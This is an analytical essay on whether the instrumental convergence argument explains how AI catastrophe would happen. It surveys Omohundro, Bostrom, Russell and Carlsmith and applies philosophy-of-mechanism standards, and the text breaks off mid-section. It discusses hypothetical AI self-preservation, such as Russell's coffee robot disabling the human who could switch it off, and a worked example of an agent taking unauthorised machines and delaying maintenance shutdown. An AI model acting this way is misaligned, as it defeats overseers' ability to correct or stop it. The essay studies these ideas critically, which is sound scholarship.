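# Is instrumental convergence a concrete causal mechanism for AI catastrophe?

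## What does the argument claim, and why ask whether it is a mechanism?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that a few goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, help an agent achieve almost any other goal. A system built to win at chess and one built to make paperclips would both do better if they kept running and had more energy, money and computing power. Since the late 2000s, some computer scientists and philosophers have used this claim to argue that a sufficiently capable AI system might resist shutdown, or take resources that people need, even though nobody gave it a harmful purpose. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in their survey *Artificial Intelligence*, review this as one of two influential arguments that AI could pose catastrophic risks. Critics and defenders of the argument disagree about whether it explains how a catastrophe would happen or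 only gives a reason to expect one.

### Agents, goals and training

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) roughly defines an agent as a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about that world, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve its goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. For most people taking a train to visit a friend, getting the ticket is an instrumental goal and seeing the friend is a final one. Bales and colleagues note that the argument requires systems that are good at the tasks by which one gains power, but not consciousness or humanlike beliefs and desires.

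Designers mostly train modern AI systems instead of writing goals into them. In reinforcement learning, a central technique, a system attempts a task, a reward function (a rule that assigns a number to each state or outcome) scores the result, and a training procedure modifies the system to do the task better. Many repetitions produce a policy, the rule by which the system chooses an action in each situation. In a large neural network, the policy is encoded in a great many learned numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them what the system is aiming at.

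A system's goal, if it has one, is distinct from its reward function. Bales and colleagues describe an experiment in which Shah and colleagues trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters, but it kept picking them up where there were no monsters and doing so wasted effort. This could mean that the system had come to want shields for their own sake, or merely that it had acquired a habit. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) offer a way to tell the difference in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They say that a policy plans towards a goal if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The convergence argument is about systems that plan in this way, working out that something would be useful and then acting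 on it.

### From chess robots to a general thesis

The argument's first influential statement is *The Basic AI Drives*, in which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a conference talk on the paper, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it will rate any action that lets this happen very low and will try to prevent it. It will also want more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, and its goal of playing chess gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. In a later post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the case for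 self-protection to a single sentence, which he said his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding.

Omohundro also explained why he expected advanced systems to be consistent planners. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ending up better off by its own standards. A system that could inspect and rewrite itself would have an incentive to remove such flaws. He argued that this process would, in the limit, produce an agent that behaves as if it maximised expected utility, that is, as if it gave each outcome a number and picked the action with the highest probability-weighted average. Tarsney assumes such agents in his analysis but doubts the arguments that optimisation must produce them.

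The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its standard definition in *The Superintelligent Will*. He wrote that some instrumental values are convergent in the sense that attaining them would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He took this to imply that such values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Much of the later criticism concerns this step from the claim that the values are useful to the claim that agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom avoided the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people do not normally have a drive to fill in their tax returns, though doing so prevents trouble that would interfere with many of their other goals.

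Bostrom discussed five convergent goals and attached conditions to all of them. The most familiar is self-preservation. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more for that goal later if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. The best-known version of this point, which Tarsney takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Bostrom added that a software agent able to duplicate itself need not care about any particular body or copy. Such an agent may care more about goal-content integrity, which means keeping its final goals unchanged, since it is more likely to serve its present goals in future if it still has them. But it might still alter its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or drop a part of them that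 takes a lot of storage and will hardly ever matter.

The other three are cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. Better reasoning improves an agent's decisions, better technology gets more out of the same inputs, and nearly every project needs matter and energy. Pursuing any of these takes effort and resources, and an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own. Bostrom expected resource acquisition to go furthest, at least for a superintelligence (an agent whose reasoning far exceeds any human's) that has efficient, mature technology and no serious rivals. Even if its goal were only to make 32 paperclips, it might keep acquiring resources. After making the paperclips, it could use more resources to verify the count, and then to verify the verification, as long as nothing else it could do had higher expected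 utility. An agent that lacks such technology, or that faces competitors of similar strength, may often find further acquisition not worth the effort.

Later writers tend to group the whole list under "power", a word Omohundro and Bostrom hardly used, and several have tried to prove theorems about power.

### An argument that leaves the goal open

Bostrom came to the instrumental convergence thesis by asking how anyone could predict what a superintelligent system would do. If its designers can reliably give it a goal of their choosing, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. If they build it by copying a human brain, it may inherit human motives. Convergent instrumental reasons are meant to help predict its behavior when an observer has neither kind of knowledge. Bostrom took that case seriously because he also defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level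 of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. On this view, we cannot infer from a system's intelligence that it cares about people rather than about the decimals of pi.

An argument of this form is goal-agnostic, which means that its conclusion does not depend on the agent's final goal. Omohundro told his audience in 2008, "I don't care what the goal is". In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose intrinsic desires we know nothing about. This generality is appealing because it extends the warning beyond AIs with one particular goal, such as making paperclips.

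The thesis is goal-agnostic, but it still assumes that the agent has goals of some kind, pursues them competently, and is in a situation where survival and resources help. It also doesn't cover every goal. An agent that wants only to do nothing has little use for money, which is why Bales and colleagues refer to a "wide variety" of final goals.

This generality is also a limitation. The same reasoning covers the chess robot, the coffee robot and Bostrom's imagined counter of sand grains because it leaves out how they differ in their goals, the origins of those goals, their abilities and who stands in their way. Bostrom acknowledged one consequence. He thought a superintelligence would predictably pursue the convergent values, but he did not think anyone could predict the specific actions it would take to do so.

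### Why ask for a mechanism

AI systems have already done serious harm, including killing pedestrians with self-driving cars. But none has caused a catastrophe, which Bales and colleagues define as globally devastating harm or a threat to human existence, autonomy or potential. We therefore can't estimate the risk by counting past cases, as an actuary does for road deaths. The lack of past catastrophes is also weak evidence of safety, because the argument concerns systems far more capable than most of those built so far. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead judged a series of premises to reach his estimate that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 is above 10 per cent.

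Without past cases, a forecast has to rest on an account of causes. The most informative accounts describe a causal mechanism, meaning parts whose activities and organisation produce an outcome from a starting condition. One can then ask whether each part exists and works as described, and where somebody could interrupt it. Ngo and colleagues concede that reasoning about things nobody has cleanly observed calls for caution, but they think it is necessary to reason about severe risks in advance, partly because new behaviours can appear in AI systems with little warning.

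Russell holds that the argument already supplies the causes, and that they are simple. In a 2019 online exchange, reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he described a small Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which actions move an agent between states that carry rewards. The agent's only reward comes from fetching the coffee, and it has no hatred or survival instinct. A human in the model has some chance *p* of switching the agent off before the coffee arrives, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1, leaving the human alone yields 1 − *p* on average and pressing the button yields 1, so the optimal policy includes pressing the button for any *p* above zero.

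The neuroscientist Tony Zador questioned whether this was the optimal solution. He argued that attacking humans is risky because they retaliate, and that a robot too powerful to fear retaliation would have endless other ways of protecting its off switch. The risk of retaliation is easy to add to the arithmetic. If pressing the button brings a chance *q* that retaliation stops the robot, pressing yields 1 − *q* and is the better choice only when *q* is smaller than *p*. Russell answered that he had described the optimum in the model as he defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Russell is right about the model, which proves that a harmful act can follow from a harmless goal. But he stipulated every link, including the button, and no calculation inside the model can establish that a real system would face such a choice.

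Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Facebook, raised a different objection, that designers would add safeguards to the objective just as carmakers add brakes. Russell replied that Facebook had given a very powerful system the wrong objective, maximising clicks, and later had to change it.

Defenders still make the case in general terms. *The Veto Variable* (2026) starts from the premise that capable agents converge on the same sub-goals "whatever their terminal goal", and tries to show that humans are a liability to an agent pursuing any goal. It argues that if a goal requires the agent to keep operating for some time, it follows logically that an early shutdown reduces how far the goal is achieved.

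Sceptics accept that survival and resources are useful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) denies that this usefulness shows that agents would pursue them to the point of disempowering humanity. He argues that the argument needs more substantive assumptions than its defenders have supplied about how a system works, how it learns and what it learned from. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about resistance to shutdown. If these critics are right, instrumental convergence describes a tendency without explaining how it leads to harm.

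Some researchers who take the danger seriously share this complaint. Ngo and colleagues believe that misaligned AI might irreversibly undermine human control over the world, but they fault most earlier writing for relying on "abstract high-level concepts" without grounding them in modern machine learning. Bales and colleagues raise a related worry, that the goals future systems actually have may not be typical of goals in general. Survival and resources could serve most goals but not those, in which case the thesis would be true but have no bearing on the systems people build.

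The dispute therefore involves two questions. The first is whether the argument describes each causal step from an agent with a goal to people losing their lives or their control over events. The second is whether the argument applies to the systems that training produces. Answering one does not settle the other. A complete causal story could be about a kind of agent that nobody ever builds. It is also possible that trained systems could show every tendency on Bostrom's list without anyone knowing how those tendencies would lead to a catastrophe.

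## What must an explanation contain to count as a causal mechanism?

Philosophers of science developed their standards for mechanisms mostly by studying biology. They were not writing about AI, but their standards help distinguish an account of how something happens from a reason to expect it. Some philosophers also defend explanations that leave out how the outcome came about, and a defender of instrumental convergence might rely on their arguments.

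### Parts, activities and the steps between them

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as entities and activities "organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. The entities are the parts, and the activities are what the parts do. One of their examples is how a signal passes from one nerve cell to another. The first cell releases a neurotransmitter, which diffuses across the gap between the cells and binds to receptors on the second cell, changing its electrical charge. This depends on organisation, because the cells have to be close together for diffusion to work, and the steps have to happen in the right order and at the right speed.

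The definition includes activities because the word "cause" conveys little by itself. Machamer and his co-authors follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that it becomes meaningful only through a more specific verb, such as "push" or "burn". Strictly speaking, they say, what cures pneumonia is something penicillin does, and an explanation has to specify what that is. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, warns about "filler terms" such as "activate", "encode" and "produce", which indicate some activity without identifying it. These terms are harmless as placeholders for future work, or when readers can look up the details. But if people forget that nobody knows what process a term stands for, they have only an illusion of understanding.

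A complete description also has no gaps between its stages, a property that Machamer and colleagues call productive continuity. In a diagram such as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and an arrow that nobody can explain is a gap. In their account of the channel that lets sodium into a nerve cell, a reader can see at each point what acts on what and why the next step follows. At rest, the inside of the cell is at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. When a change in charge spreads along the cell's membrane, it repels a positively charged, corkscrew-shaped section of the channel protein, which rotates and opens a pore. Other parts of the protein bend into the pore, and their pattern of charges lets sodium through selectively. Sodium ions flow in and raise the voltage inside to a peak of about +50 millivolts.

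Machamer and colleagues observe that explanations in every field stop at parts and activities that its members regard as unproblematic. Molecular biologists, for example, stop at molecules and chemical bonds, without having to continue down to quantum physics. An account of how an AI system caused harm could likewise stop at the system's plans and actions, without describing the numbers in its neural network, if researchers understood plans and actions well enough to treat them as basic. They may not, and Machamer and colleagues only suspected that their analysis would extend to cognitive or social mechanisms.

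### Incomplete accounts and false ones

Scientists rarely describe a mechanism in full. A mechanism schema is an abstract description that someone can fill in with known parts and activities. The usual example is the "central dogma" of molecular biology, which James Watson drew as DNA → RNA → protein. It leaves out almost all the detail, but a biologist can say what each arrow stands for. A mechanism sketch, by contrast, has gaps that nobody yet knows how to fill.

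Research on protein synthesis provides a clear example of a sketch. A protein is a chain of amino acids in a particular order. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that showed where cells assemble the chain and what supplies the energy, but not what puts the amino acids in order. Watson filled this gap in 1954 by proposing that RNA has holes of different shapes, and that each kind of amino acid drops into the hole that fits it. His proposal specified the parts and what they do, and it agreed with the evidence then available, but it was wrong. Researchers soon found that the RNA in ribosomes, the structures that assemble the chain, is very similar across species whose DNA differs greatly. RNA so uniform could hardly have holes varied enough to produce such different proteins. The order actually comes from hydrogen bonds between two other kinds of RNA, which neither diagram included.

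An account can be free of gaps and still be false. Craver distinguishes how-possibly models, which describe parts that might produce the outcome, from how-actually models, which describe the parts that really do. How-plausibly models lie in between and fit the known constraints more or less well. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2020) treats completeness and truth as separate dimensions for judging an account.

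Russell's model of the coffee robot has no gaps, but it remains a how-possibly model until someone finds its steps in a real system. Machamer and colleagues point out that a false mechanism can make an event just as intelligible as a true one, so feeling that we understand how a machine might act against its operators is not evidence that any machine would.

How abstract a schema is also differs from how many cases it covers. The schema DNA → RNA → protein holds for most protein synthesis in most species, while RNA → protein, the schema for some RNA viruses, is equally abstract but applies to far fewer cases. Bostrom's claim about "a wide range of final goals" is both abstract and broad, but it can still count as a schema if somebody can fill in the details for a particular system.

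### Changing the cause to see whether the effect changes

Some models predict an outcome well without explaining it. Craver's examples include Ptolemy's system of circles, which gives the positions of the planets but not the reason they move, and the barometer, which predicts sunny weather but doesn't cause it. To distinguish explanation from prediction, he draws on the philosopher James Woodward, who in 2003 tied explanation to the results of interventions. An intervention changes the supposed cause in a way that could affect the outcome only through that cause, with other influences held fixed. If the outcome changes, the supposed cause is a real one. A barometer reading fails this test because moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

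On this view, a better explanation answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Craver illustrates the problem of lacking such an explanation with Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube. When Povinelli added a trap in the floor of the tube, only three of seven chimpanzees learned to push from the side that avoided it. When he turned the tube over so that the trap was on top and could catch nothing, they kept inserting the stick from the same side. They had learned a rule that worked but apparently did not know what its success depended on. Observers of AI systems could be in the same position if they learn that some kinds of system resist shutdown without learning what the resistance depends on.

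A cause can pass Woodward's test before anyone knows the mechanism. Doctors could establish that aspirin relieves headaches by giving it to some patients and not to others, decades before pharmacologists found out how it works. A continuous process can also connect two events when the second doesn't depend on the first. If two children throw stones at a window and the first stone breaks it a moment before the second would have, an unbroken path leads from the first child's throw to the broken glass, but stopping that throw would not have saved the window. The philosopher Stuart Glennan distinguishes causal productivity, which connects events through a continuous process, from causal relevance, which holds between an event and the facts on which it depends. Mechanists do not all agree about which is fundamental, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports considerable disagreement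 among them about causation itself.

### Explanations that leave the details out on purpose

So far, a missing detail has counted as either a harmless omission or a defect. Two well-known accounts treat it as a strength.

*Program Explanation* (2024), a reprint of an essay that Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit first published in 1990, argues that a property can be causally relevant to an effect without producing it. In a standard example, a sealed glass flask cracks when the water inside it boils. Particular molecules break the glass by hitting a weak point. But the temperature also explains the crack, because at that temperature some molecules or other were almost certain to hit the glass hard enough. The temperature is like a computer program, which ensures that certain things happen although electrical events in the machine bring them about. Naming the individual molecules instead would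 lose information, because it would suggest that the flask might have survived if those molecules had missed.

In *Equilibrium explanation* (1983), the philosopher Elliott Sober made a related argument using the biologist R. A. Fisher's account of why many species have about as many males as females. Every offspring has one father and one mother. If a population has 20 males and 80 females, and they produce 160 young, the average male has eight offspring and the average female has two. Parents who tend to have sons will have more grandchildren, and if the tendency is heritable, it will spread until males are no longer scarce. The same reasoning applies in reverse when females are scarce, so the population settles at an equal ratio whichever side it starts from. Fisher's account leaves out what the ratio used to be and which animals mated with which. Sober concluded that it explains the ratio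 without being a causal explanation, because it shows that the actual history made no difference to the result. Other philosophers reply that Fisher's account is still about causes, since it describes what would push the population back from any starting point.

*Optimality Explanations* makes a related argument in defence of biological models that represent the constraints and trade-offs a trait faces. It holds that many of these models explain in the same way as Fisher's and are not incomplete causal accounts. *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* makes a similar claim about models of capacities such as object recognition.

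Instrumental convergence resembles these cases, since it too concerns an outcome that is supposed to come about whatever the particulars. One might say that having a long-term goal, whatever it is, "programs" for an interest in survival, as the temperature programs for the crack. But the temperature explains the crack only because physics makes it almost certain that enough fast molecules will strike the glass. Fisher's argument rests on an inference that holds for every unequal ratio, given random mating, parents who differ in their mix of sons and daughters, and sons that take no more resources to raise than daughters. In both cases there is a proof, or something close to one, that the omitted details don't matter. A defender of instrumental convergence would need something similar to justify leaving out the particulars.

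### Is natural selection a mechanism?

Biologists often call natural selection a mechanism, and philosophers have argued for two decades about whether they should. That debate is the closest precedent for a dispute about instrumental convergence. Selection is usually said to occur when the members of a population differ in some trait, the difference affects how many offspring they have, and the offspring inherit the trait. This definition applies to moths and bacteria alike.

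*Thinking About Evolutionary Mechanisms* (Skipper and Millstein, 2004) compares natural selection with the definition of a mechanism by Machamer and colleagues and with one by Glennan, who defined a mechanism as a complex system whose interacting parts produce a behaviour. It concludes that selection fits neither. *Problems for Natural Selection as a Mechanism* (Havstad, 2011) lists the three difficulties Skipper and Millstein found, which concern organisation, productive continuity and regularity. In a nerve cell, the parts of the sodium channel have definite positions, the activity at one stage brings about the next, and the process runs in much the same way each time. Finches on an island have no such arrangement, and a better beak may or may not save a particular bird. Skipper and Millstein did not rule selection out for good, but called for a conception of mechanism that would allow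 for chance and for more than one possible chain of causes.

In 2008 Benjamin Barros argued that how regular a mechanism has to be depends on the purpose of the explanation, according to Pérez-González and Luque's *Evolutionary Causes as Mechanisms*. An explanation that also supports predictions may rest on a stochastic mechanism, one whose results are only probable. Barros called such a mechanism biased if it makes the result more than 50 per cent likely, and he classed natural selection as a biased stochastic mechanism with two levels. His main example was a population of shore snails that crabs eat. At the individual level, crabs succeed more often with snails whose shells have a high spire than with low-spired ones. At the population level, low spires become more common over the generations. Barros then redrew his diagram of the population level without crabs or snails, to represent natural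 selection in general.

Havstad objects that this general version covers too much. Barros had said that a full explanation needs both levels, but he generalised only one. When she fills in the other, the result fits a person picking black marbles out of a bowl of red and black ones just as well as it fits evolution. Its parts are a source of selective pressure and a population under selection, which are identified only by the roles they play. A biologist, by contrast, can recognise DNA by its chemistry without knowing that it helps to make proteins. Havstad compares selection to respiration, which mammals carry out with lungs, fish with gills and insects with spiracles. Each of these is a mechanism, but a mechanism of respiration in general could consist only of something that respires, something it respires and the act of respiring.

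Further research filled such gaps for protein synthesis, but she denies that it will do so for selection, because evolutionary theory is already a mature science and the obstacle is the variety of the cases. She concludes that selection is mechanistic in particular cases, such as the crabs and snails, but that in general it is an abstract process. Explaining how selection works requires the details of a particular case, which the general description of what selection is leaves out.

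Pérez-González and Luque add a different criticism of Barros. A mechanism is supposed to explain a change in a whole by what its parts do, but at his upper level the population is both the whole and the part. He therefore describes a series of causal relations at one level, without any lower-level parts to explain them. They also doubt that selection is stochastic, because textbook models treat it as deterministic and introduce chance as a separate cause, genetic drift. They concede that this deterministic treatment could be an idealisation.

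The two sides disagree less than it seems. Glennan, in *The Many Mechanisms of Natural Selection*, says that the debate has confused three claims: that processes of selection are mechanistic, that selection is a type of mechanism, and that explanations by selection are mechanistic. Havstad's position is roughly to accept the first and reject the second. Elsewhere, Glennan says that the causal production in selection happens in the lives of individual organisms. Millstein (2013), in *Natural Selection and Causal Productivity*, came to think that populations are productive too. She agreed that selection doesn't fit accounts of mechanism that break a whole into its parts, but held that something can produce an effect without being divisible that way.

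Havstad's reasoning seems right about the general pattern, and it applies to instrumental convergence more easily than Barros's does. "An agent with a goal" and "a useful resource" also describe roles, and they cover both chess programs and burglars. But the precedent is only partly discouraging, because none of these writers thinks natural selection is less real or important for failing a philosopher's definition. People accept natural selection because biologists can say what ate what and why in many cases. There are no completed cases of AI catastrophe, so nobody can rely on the general pattern with the same confidence.

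### Four tests

The literature on mechanisms suggests four questions to ask about the convergence argument. No author discussed here proposes them as a set or applies them to AI, and they do not define a mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, mechanists have generally avoided stating necessary and sufficient conditions, and an account may meet one standard but not another.

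1. Does the account name the parts and what they do? This requirement comes from Machamer and colleagues, with Craver's warning about filler terms attached. "The system takes control" is a filler term unless someone can say what the system does, to what, and by what means. Havstad's complaint about parts that have only a role in common belongs here as well.

2. Is there a continuous path from the starting condition to the outcome? A gap that nobody can fill makes the account a sketch. If someone can fill it with known activities, the account is a schema, however brief. Someone who wants to skip the path altogether, in the manner of Fisher, owes an argument that every path leads to the same place.

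3. Does intervening on the cause change the effect? For instrumental convergence, the supposed cause is an agent's recognition that survival or resources would help it achieve its goal. An experimenter would have to remove that reason, leave everything else alone and see whether the behaviour stops. Behaviour that continued regardless would point to some other cause.

4. Does the account say which systems will show the effect, and when? Machamer and colleagues require set-up conditions, and Craver holds that a good explanation reveals where a relationship would break down. A general model can be correct and still silent on this point. Fisher's says what happens to the sex ratio if mating is random and parents vary, and a biologist has to go and look at a species to learn whether they do. An argument about AI needs conditions of the same sort, covering the system's goals, its abilities and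 the opposition it faces, stated precisely enough that someone could check them before the harm occurs.

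## Which steps from a goal to a catastrophe does the argument describe?

Suppose a research institute gives an AI agent a computing job that needs 1,200 machine-hours and is due in 100 hours. With its ten machines, the agent would finish 20 hours late. Two more machines would let it finish exactly on time, and two are idle nearby, but nobody has given it permission to use them. The institute's technicians may also switch the agent off for maintenance before it finishes.

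Several things must happen for this to end in catastrophe. Training must have given the agent a goal that finishing the job would serve. The agent must see that extra machines, or staying switched on, would help with that goal, and it must choose a plan that secures them. It must then take so much that it seriously harms people, and defeat anyone who tries to stop it. The result must also be bad enough to count as a catastrophe. Instrumental convergence explains well why the extra machines are useful to the agent, and its defenders and critics disagree mostly about the other steps.

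### Carlsmith's six premises

The fullest published version of the argument is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimates the probability that six claims will all be true by 2070, judging each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The labels below are Thorstad's.

1. *Possibility*: people will be able to build, and afford, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, engineering or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve.
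2. *Incentives*: there will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. *Alignment Difficulty*: systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look worth using.
4. *Power-Seeking*: some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and with large effects, for example by causing more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
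5. *Disempowerment*: some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. *Catastrophe*: this loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimated in April 2021 that the chance of all six premises being true was about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

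Instrumental convergence supports only the middle steps in this list. Thorstad points out that writers use it to support Power-Seeking, because power would serve many different goals, and Alignment Difficulty, because it is hard to find a useful goal that power would not serve. Self-preservation also partly supports Disempowerment, since it answers the objection that people could simply switch a dangerous system off, but Disempowerment depends mostly on whether people or AI systems are stronger. Possibility and Incentives are forecasts about technology and business, and Catastrophe is partly a value judgement.

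Carlsmith's statement of convergence is narrower than Bostrom's. It applies only to systems that are already misaligned, which do things their designers did not intend because something is wrong with their objectives. If such a system plans in pursuit of those objectives and understands how power works, he says, we should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways too. He does not treat every misaligned act as a step towards catastrophe. An AI that runs an electrical grid might, during certain storms, send electricity to one town and leave another without. That could do a lot of harm, but it doesn't threaten humanity's future, because the system is not hacking into extra computers to improve its calculations or resisting the engineers who want to take back the grid.

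He also lists what a power-seeking system might do, from making backup copies of itself and getting money to manipulating politics and taking control of factories. An account of a mechanism needs activities like these, but the list does not put them in a sequence. We cannot infer from the convergence thesis which of them a given system would choose, or how making a backup copy would lead to control of a factory.

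### From a useful means to a chosen plan

Thorstad separates two claims in Bostrom's definition of the thesis. Goal Realization is the claim that certain means would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means. Goal Pursuit is harder to establish because it is about what agents will do, and agents usually have several goals at once. Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

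Some published arguments go from the claim that an action would be useful for an AI system's goals to the claim that the system will attempt it, without explaining the step between them. For example, Dung argues in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that because disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals, AI systems with such goals will try to do it.

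Critics had objected that plenty of intelligent people show little interest in power. Carlsmith answers that most people don't try to found a billion-dollar company, because the effort would rarely pay off, but they would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. On this view, their restraint owes a lot to their circumstances. They are about as capable as their neighbours, and laws and other people limit what they can get. An AI that could gain power easily would have less reason to hold back.

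The cheque and bank robbery examples lead to different conclusions because picking up a cheque, as Carlsmith describes it, violates nobody's principles. His example shows that agents take power when doing so takes little effort and they have no objection to the means. Thorstad stipulates that he would get away with the robbery, so a lack of opportunity can't be what stops him. Carlsmith also grants that ethical constraints restrain people. Both therefore accept that whether an agent pursues a useful means depends on what else it cares about, not just on how useful the means is.

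Whether an agent seeks power also depends on how it plans. Carlsmith calls convergence an empirical claim, and he can imagine a version of the grid AI that plans cleverly to favour one town but never considers a plan that involves seeking power. Training might produce this habit, since developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they notice. He suspects that this would take "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep overlooking something that it is able to see and that would serve its objectives. But he also says that this part of the argument is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. A system might loosely count as a planner without planning consistently enough for the prediction to hold.

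In the computing example, Goal Realization is a matter of arithmetic, since the job finishes on time with twelve machines but not with ten. To predict that the agent will take the two idle machines, we would also have to know whether it cares about permission, whether it considers unauthorised plans at all, and what other options it has, such as asking the technicians.

### How much power is enough?

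An agent that pursues power may pursue only a little of it. Thorstad's strongest claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue the convergent means so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Most people want their salary every month, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over everybody else. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find ruling the world unappealing. Proving Goal Pursuit would not prove Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because someone who works for a salary is already pursuing money.

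With twelve machines, the job takes exactly 100 hours and just meets the deadline. A thirteenth would finish it about eight hours early, leaving useful spare time in case of a breakdown, and a fourteenth would save less than seven hours more. After the deadline, machines are worth nothing to an agent that only wants this job done on time. Bostrom's paperclip maker kept acquiring resources because he gave it mature technology, no serious rivals and an interest in even the smallest gain in certainty. We would have to add similar assumptions to explain why this agent would acquire a thousand machines instead of twelve.

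In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes narrow goals from broad ones. A share-trading system with a narrow goal might try to give good advice on one trade within the next minute. One with a broad goal might try to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. Only the broad goal gives the system a reason to keep going. Carlsmith likewise thinks that short-term goals are safer, because they leave less time to gain power and benefit from it. But he expects people to want systems with long-term goals so that they can automate long-term work, such as running a company. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether systems will develop broad goals.

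In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc raises the point about degree in response to the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who had used convergence as one of several reasons to doubt that extremely powerful AI systems would spare humanity. Svarc says that a father needs some power to look after his children, but it does not follow that more power is always in his interest. He argues that the three philosophers would need the much stronger premise that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI's best way of achieving everything it cares about is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity. He compares AI systems to nation states, which also have long-term goals and conflicting interests. He says that anyone who predicted that states would destroy humanity would have to give a "concrete mechanism", perhaps one that mentioned nuclear weapons and the psychology of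 the people in charge of them.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to most of this. They reply that they claimed only a modest chance that alignment will fail over thousands of years, so convergence need only lower the chance of success by a few percentage points. They also add the assumption that people might constantly destroy and replace AI systems, take the products of their work and frustrate most of their goals, which would make a desire for survival or power more likely to lead to disaster. The estimate is then the product of three probabilities: that an AI seeks power and self-preservation, that people treat it very badly, and that a catastrophe follows if both are true. If each were one in three, a figure chosen only for illustration, the product would be about 4 per cent.

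A risk of that size would be worth worrying about, and one can believe in it without a proof of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. But the last of the three probabilities covers nearly everything that Svarc asked Cappelen and colleagues to describe, and giving those steps a joint probability doesn't explain how any of them would happen. Cappelen and colleagues do offer one causal consideration. States keep the peace partly because each fears the damage the other could do, and humans may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI.

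### The same gap in the argument about shutdown

*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also by Thorstad, disputes the corresponding argument about survival. According to that argument, survival is useful to agents, so they are likely to pursue it and therefore likely to avoid being switched off. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on all its final goals together. Staying switched on may help with one goal, such as finishing a job, but conflict with another, such as respecting people's preferences. Predicting whether an agent will avoid shutdown therefore requires assumptions about which goals it has, how much each weighs and how it balances them. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an agent could prefer to keep running but still prefer to stop once somebody tells it to.

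Whether resisting shutdown is dangerous depends on the situation as well as the agent's goals. If the computing agent put off its maintenance until the job was done, it would have resisted shutdown without endangering anyone beyond the institute. The argument for catastrophe works only if agents resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe unless they are shut down, and such a catastrophe would interfere with a great many final goals. One could assume that agents place no value on human welfare, or that their other goals often outweigh it, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes these as strong premises that do not follow from the usefulness of survival. A defender might reply that an agent can obstruct people trying to prevent a disaster without wanting or even foreseeing it. That is true, but the danger then depends on what the agent fails to understand,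 which the convergence thesis also leaves out.

### Can misalignment fill the gap?

Proponents usually complete the argument by claiming that AI systems will lack the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank. Thorstad calls this the argument from misalignment. Its premises are that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that such agents would be likely to pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. Two known problems with training support it.

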